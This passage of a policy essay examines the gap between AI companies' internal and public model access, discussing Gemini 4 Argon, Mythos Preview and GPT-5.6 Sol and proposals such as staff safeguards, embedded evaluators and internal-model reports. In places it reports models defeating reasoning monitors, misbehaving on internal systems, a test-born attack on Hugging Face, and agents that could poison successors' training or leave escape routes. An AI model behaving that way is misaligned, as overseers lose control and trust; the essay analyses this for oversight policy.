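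The starting probability also matters a great deal. An observer who began at 10 per cent would end at 78 per cent instead of 40 if the company withheld the model after meeting its condition. People who start out disagreeing about a company's intentions will probably still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

### Gemini 4 Argon

When Google announced its flagship model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, thousands of its employees were already using it, according to Riley's (2026) *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. The only outsiders with access belonged to the Fairwind Program, which Google had opened in early September and which by then included more than 650 organisations. Google vets these organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work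 tasks*.

Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google restricted the model to prevent misuse by hackers. That reason applies less to vetted staff. Google gave a version without the guardrails on hacking to Fairwind members as well as its own internal teams, so insiders weren't the only people who had it. It is unclear which internal teams have this version. If Google applied its Fairwind rules internally, its security engineers would get it, but most of the programmers who use Argon to rewrite old code would not.

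In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's conclusion that, without safeguards, the model might be approaching the company's thresholds for hacking, biological weapons information and stealth. The stealth threshold concerns a model's potential to undermine or evade human oversight, which is at least as worrying inside the company as outside it. To address these risks, Google monitors Argon's reasoning and actions and has a response team on hand. If this covers employees' agents as well as customers', Google is treating the two groups consistently on stealth. However, thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, although doing so somewhat reduces its performance on hard tasks.

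Google's staff used Argon for more than testing. Google reported that teams using it in the company's coding tool submitted over 35 per cent more agent-written code and reversed nearly a third fewer changes. Argon agents also found savings that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that, in one quantum computing example, the model beat a published result by 40 per cent.

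Such gains would be more worrying if they were speeding up development of the next model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although AI is automating some parts of it. This is Google's own judgement. The report has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, but no such section for AI R&D, the hazard that depends most on internal use.

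Google gave no date for releasing Gemini 4 Argon and no standard that its guardrails had to meet. It promised only to "gather feedback from early testers as we iterate on guardrails" and to release the model as soon as possible, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. But about two weeks after the announcement, it released Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, while keeping the version without hacking guardrails for vetted defenders. The prompt release is better evidence of Google's intentions than the promise was. The full lag between internal use and release was longer, because staff had the model before the announcement.

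Argon was also not far ahead of the models outsiders could already buy. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Argon tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of many benchmarks. On Google's own charts, it scored 77.9 per cent on a test of long software tasks, against 74.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its lead was wider on a test of business work, at 51.3 to 42.5 per cent. Google's staff therefore had a tool that was only somewhat better for some jobs.

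iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes Google employees who found Argon uneven at coding and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were moving faster. Others believed Google had caught up. On balance, Argon looks like a staged release by a company trying to keep pace with its rivals.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

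Anthropic restricted outside access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which again was a weaker reason to restrict staff. But early versions had also misbehaved on Anthropic's own systems, and that risk applied fully to internal use. Anthropic changed the training while staff kept using the model. It can defend this choice because staff use had revealed the faults, but under the test it would have to do so.

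The public got a filtered model of the same class in June, which fits a staged release. AI Futures Notes tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. Even if that is right, Anthropic may simply have been too cautious.

The government imposed the restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the wider gap is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions. The restriction was meant to keep people outside OpenAI from hacking with the model, but no limit on customers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own tests. The government had not finished designing its review, so outsiders could not tell what OpenAI had to show to get the restriction lifted.

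### Good motives and false alarms

Suppose a developer withholds a hacking model for a year, only to protect hospitals. During that year, its staff can find flaws that nobody else can, and its researchers can use the model to build a better one. A new chief executive or owner could take over those advantages without sharing its motive, and so could a government that forced the company to cooperate. The gap is evidence of who has power as well as what they intend.

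Sharing the model with selected partners reduces the concentration of power but doesn't remove it, because the company still chooses the partners. AI Futures Notes suggests that such arrangements may miss most of the benefits of public release, including a wider understanding of what AI can do. This seems too pessimistic for hacking, since a few hundred organisations that maintain important software can protect many people who never use the model.

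A sceptic could object that a gap is useless as a warning sign because every careful developer tests models before release and so has one, which keeps the likelihood ratio close to 1. Treating a gap as a warning sign might even reward recklessness, because a company that released every model on the day it finished training would have no gap.

It is best to treat a growing gap as a reason to ask questions, much as a doctor orders more tests after a high blood pressure reading. False alarms are less of a problem here than in a test given to millions of people, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Even if the gap grew at all of them every year, investigators would have few enough cases to ask each company for its reason, check whether the reason also applies to staff, and find out whether a release condition exists.

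A careful developer could also reduce the gap without releasing anything, by placing its own staff under the same restriction as outside users. Treating a growing gap as a warning sign therefore doesn't have to punish caution. But this argument fails if nobody has the authority to question the developer or the access to check its answers. People would then see the warning year after year and learn to ignore it.

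### Capability that nobody announces

Missed warnings could be worse than false ones. Stix and colleagues treat the undetected accumulation of power as one of their two priority scenarios, and a company doing this deliberately would have strong reason to say nothing about its best model.

This can make a visible gap evidence that a company is not heading for control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful developers announce an unreleased model 60 per cent of the time and companies heading for control do so only 20 per cent of the time. From a starting probability of 2 per cent, an announcement would lower the probability of control to under 1 per cent, and silence would raise it to about 4 per cent. Silence is weak evidence, because many companies have nothing to announce. But outsiders who watch only the visible gaps will be most suspicious of the companies that disclose the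 most.

The definitions can also miss some models. AI Futures Notes points out that a company might restrict a model to a small internal group. The model would then never become generally available to staff, so the release lag would never start, and a chart like METR's would omit the model. A few researchers, or an executive and two assistants, could use the company's best model for a year while both the lag and the gap appeared to be zero.

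A comparison of benchmark scores would also miss a helpful-only copy of a public model, or a much larger computing budget for the same model. To find any of these, an investigator would need a complete list of the company's models and their variants, and records of who ran them and with how much computing power.

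## Proposals to hold insiders and outsiders to the same rules

An equal-treatment rule would apply any limit placed on outsiders to the developer too, unless a stated reason justifies the difference. Toh (2026) supports the general idea in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written on behalf of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal institute. He argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

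A developer can treat insiders and outsiders more equally by giving outsiders more access or its staff less. More access for outsiders can let people abuse a dangerous capability, while less access for staff slows research, including research that makes models safer. Some researchers would therefore keep the difference and make companies report it, but the public would then depend on reports that the companies can redact.

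### Research only with released models

Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own AI R&D. He wants the public to be able to see any sudden speedup in AI progress. He thinks the rule would be clear, wouldn't badly hurt the companies' revenue, and would let the US keep its lead over China. He concedes that it would not slow progress enough on its own.

Brinton's rule would give a company a selfish reason to release its models, because its researchers would have to wait for access along with the public. At present, the researchers can use a model during even a long delay before its release.

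Amodei suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a better one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which the company must first have had the model on public release for at least 90 days.

If the release of Fable 5 had unlocked Mythos for research, as Patel's example assumes, Brinton's rule would have kept Mythos out of AI R&D for the 15 weeks that the public waited. Patel's rule would have kept it out until 7 September, about 28 weeks in all. Anthropic would presumably have released Fable 5 sooner under either rule. This incentive to release sooner is the proposal's benefit but also its main danger, because a company in a hurry might release a model before its filters are ready.

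Patel doesn't want companies to skip this work. He argues that if a company can't trust its monitors to catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, it can't trust them in its own data centre either, where agents could poison the next model's training data or leave that model a way to escape. He thinks the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before a model builds its successor. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, makes the same argument in terms of stakes, saying that a company should take the smaller risk first.

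This argument is persuasive about loss of control but less so about misuse. A monitor that watches a company's own agents doesn't have to withstand thousands of strangers who keep rewording a request until it gets through. A model could therefore be safe enough for vetted researchers and still too easy to trick for general release. Brinton's rule would bar the company from doing research with that model until it had better filters, even though the risk of misuse hardly applies to its staff.

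A company could also release a model in name only, at a price nobody would pay or with a limit of a few answers a day. A law would have to specify what counts as a public release, how far the internal version may differ from the public one, and which work counts as AI R&D. Patel would let companies make the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use it while American companies wait. That precaution is sensible, but outsiders would then lack the ability that insiders value most.

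Companies seem unlikely to adopt such a rule voluntarily. Patel expects them to release their best models later and later, because a release requires work that doesn't advance research, such as legal reviews, agreements with cloud companies and training in how to design slides. They may also fear a public backlash if each new model threatens more jobs.

### Sooner release and earlier precautions

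AI Futures Notes, a blog of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes a more flexible position. It tentatively recommends that companies not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it would, like Brinton, have companies release them before using them for that research.

The author worries that well-meant laws could widen the gap between insiders and outsiders, because the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all attach duties to release. This criticism is only partly fair to SB 53, since some of its duties also cover internal use. A proposal to make developers liable for serious harm could also widen the gap, because a company that has to pay for what its customers do with a model has one more reason to keep the model to itself.

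Earlier release could help more people understand what AI can do, let more defenders prepare and give outside safety researchers better models to study. It could also help attackers. AI Futures Notes judges that delaying release is good for preventing misuse in the near term, unclear in the medium term and probably bad in the long term, though its author is far from confident. Even if the author is right about the long term, officials who would have to answer for an attack next month may not accept the added near-term risk of earlier release.

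The other half of the advice is to take precautions earlier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one way to do this. A developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. For a fixed number of days, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The auditor could later compare hashes to confirm that staff were using the version the company had tested, without holding the weights.

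The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang rejects a ban on further training because it would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could clear one checkpoint for one purpose, such as stopping a model that was already causing damage.

The AI Futures Project has also suggested a much longer delay, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, its researchers would be using models about 22 points behind the newest, more than four times the average gap between its internal and public models. Progress would presumably slow under such a rule, so the actual gap would be smaller.

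A company could evade annawang's rule by labelling ordinary work as safety testing. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company could also claim that a new model was not that much more capable. annawang would penalise the company if this claim turned out to be wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that tests may miss problems that show up in real work, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did. Ten days of tests would probably have found more, but perhaps not everything. A company might do better to limit staff to low-stakes work with the model for a period after the tests.

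### Release safeguards for staff by default

A developer could give employees the same refusals, filters and monitoring as customers without changing its release dates. Anyone who needed a less restricted model would request an exception, naming the model, the safeguard, the reason and an end date. Someone the requester can't promote or dismiss would have to approve it. Evaluators who measure a model's hacking ability would get exceptions routinely, while a programmer fixing a database would rarely need one.

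In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack, a customer product's safeguards sharply reduced such behaviour, which supports this approach. Some companies already do part of what the rule would require. Two, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that they allow only temporary access to helpful-only models.

The main drawback is that filters would interrupt some harmless work. Suppose a company's staff have 10,000 sessions with a model each day, the filters interrupt 4 per cent of them, and each interruption wastes five minutes. The company would lose about 33 hours of work a day, roughly what four employees work. These numbers are invented, although 4 per cent is in line with Anthropic's figure for Fable 5. For a company with thousands of staff, this loss would be small compared with months of delayed research.

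Exceptions could easily become permanent. An end date would have forced someone to review the setting that left Anthropic's contractors without bioweapons filters for 11 months. A company could also approve every request for an exception, so outsiders would need to know how many it had granted and refused, and whether executives held any.

Even a strict version of these proposals would let staff use a better model than the public for as long as the company liked. But it would create a record, missing today, of who had used an unrestricted model, including the chief executive.

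### Access for outside researchers and defenders

If a company won't release a model to everyone, it could give selected outsiders access on the day its general staff get it. Defenders could start fixing software earlier, and independent researchers could look for faults that the company missed.

Giving outsiders a model at the same time as insiders would not give them equal capability. The essay *Model access for third parties* distinguishes several barriers. A company may withhold a model or release it late. It may also add safeguards that do not bind insiders, charge high prices, limit use, or forbid outsiders to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own tasks). A hospital's security team that got the model on the first day could still face the safeguards, high prices, usage limits and ban on fine-tuning.

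Project Glasswing and Google's Fairwind Program show that companies can run restricted access on a fairly large scale, but governments may object. The White House opposed Anthropic's wish to admit more organisations to Glasswing, according to Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks*. Anthropic did expand the programme in June.

Every additional user is also another person who could leak or misuse the model. Suppose 10,000 outside researchers each had 20 sessions a day, and human reviewers read one session in a thousand. They would read 200 transcripts a day, which a small team could manage. But a harmful session would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching a reviewer unless an automated monitor flagged it. Even a reviewer might struggle to recognize misuse by researchers who test helpful-only models, because asking for dangerous information is part of their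 job.

A company could technically meet the requirement by choosing friendly partners or giving them a weaker version. Business Today reports that one option under consideration is to offer the most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Outsiders would get some benefit from these systems but couldn't freely examine them.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a post on LessWrong, proposes opening internal models to competitors as well. A company would have less reason to spend heavily on a better coding model if its rivals could use the result at once. It might wait for someone else to build one and spend its money elsewhere. If every company reasoned this way, the race would slow without a law requiring it, and any one company would be unlikely to end up with sole access to the best model.

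The post may be too optimistic about how much the proposal would slow AI. In the earlier example of Leader and Rival, immediate access to Leader's newest model speeds up Rival's research, which stops Leader's lead from growing. The industry as a whole would slow down only if companies cut their investment enough to outweigh this speedup. The proposal is therefore better supported as a way to prevent exclusive control than as a way to slow AI.

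### Reports on internal models

Charnock and colleagues would have companies answer questions in four categories:

- capabilities, including how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use
- usage, including which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
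- safety mitigations, including how the company monitors the models and whether it has tried to fool its own monitors
- governance, including which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it reviews its rules after an incident

A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because companies usually publish system cards when they release a model, and the cards could omit models used only internally.

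They accept that companies could start with the questions that are least risky to answer, and recommend four. The most useful is probably what proportion of training changes an expert reviews. It concerns the work that shapes the next model, and a fall from, say, 90 to 20 per cent would be hard to hide in vague language. A company could still inflate the figure with reviews that last a few seconds, so the question also covers how the reviews are done.

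Disclosure also carries risks. Rivals could learn about a training run or copy a new use for AI. Criminals or a misaligned model could learn how the monitoring works and evade it. A company might look less closely at its own practices so that it has nothing embarrassing to report, or excuse its weak rules by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators. They expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a company compiles a full inventory of its models.

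They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a published record could later expose them. This seems too generous, because a record exposes a false claim only if someone else can learn the truth. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's Anthropic assessment, and METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything in that post.

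METR has published a risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe the report as the first assessment of internal use across several companies.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated AI R&D. It also proposes giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, partly so that the government has people who can understand what the companies tell it.

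*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a far more radical idea from the AI Futures Project. Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run, so companies would have nothing left to redact. The idea is part of a proposed agreement in which the US and China regulate frontier AI together. Without that agreement, total transparency would give every developer the methods that Anthropic removed from METR's report to avoid speeding up other developers.

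### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can check the company's reports against its records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator can't learn about those procedures by testing the model alone. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

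Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators on 12 September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's first agreements, with four groups. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the groups can get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

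Each organisation has a limited task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo will look for models' attempts to undermine their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

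That right is valuable because the evaluators face many limits. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation. None of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who wanted to report an executive's misuse of a model would therefore have a poor chance of doing so quietly through the evaluators.

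Zvi adds that Transluce can't publish its results on internal-only models, and that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. Balesni recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised it.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. A cautious start is reasonable for a company that has to protect its model weights, but it is less clear why security would require OpenAI to know about every serious conversation.

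The four assessments also focus on what models do rather than what people do with them, and this is their most important omission for assessing the risk of exclusive control. They might detect an agent that sabotages its successor, but they aren't designed to detect an executive who uses a helpful-only model for political strategy.

Outside investigators would need time and staff as well as wide access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that those agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

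Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes another constraint in METR's earlier work. Evaluators had to justify in advance how each piece of information they wanted to publish related to misalignment. They could ask about dangers they already suspected but had little room to discover new ones.

Anthropic's progress is harder to judge. Amodei says evaluators have begun work, but METR's study of AI R&D was not part of that programme. The study began before the pledge, and McCandlish called it separate, according to ETV Bharat.

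*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a critical essay from September, objects that large companies can afford evaluators and audits more easily than smaller developers of open-weight models can. A rule could spare these smaller developers much of the burden by exempting any developer that publishes a model's weights as soon as its own staff begin to use the model, because such a developer has little capability that is available only internally and would need inspection.

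### What each proposal would equalise

| Proposal | Earlier or stronger models | Fewer safeguards | Wider permissions | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only released models for AI R&D | Removes the lead in research, but not in other work | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Release sooner and take precautions earlier | Shortens the lead | Adds tests before staff use | Could delay access to company systems | No effect |
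| Keep release safeguards on for staff | No effect | Removes the difference, apart from recorded exceptions | Limits some tools if staff use the public harness | No effect |
| Give selected outsiders access with staff | Removes the lead for those outsiders | Only if they get the same version | No effect | Only if they also get a large budget |
| Report on internal models | Reveals the difference | Reveals the difference | Reveals the difference | Reveals the share of computing that internal models use |
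| Place evaluators inside | Can check the company's account | Can check it | Can check it | Can check it if the agreement covers usage records |

Some of these proposals would work better together than alone. For example, evaluators would have more to check if the company kept a record of exceptions, and a fingerprint of each checkpoint would make it harder to leave a model off the inventory.

But some of the proposals conflict. Brinton's rule makes an early release more valuable to a company, which increases the pressure to finish its safeguards quickly. The wait annawang proposes reduces the pressure on safety testers but could leave the public waiting as long as before. People who fear misuse by strangers will probably prefer the wait, while those who fear a secret lead will probably prefer release.

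None of the proposals would require a company to match its own computing budget for outsiders, so staff would keep that advantage.
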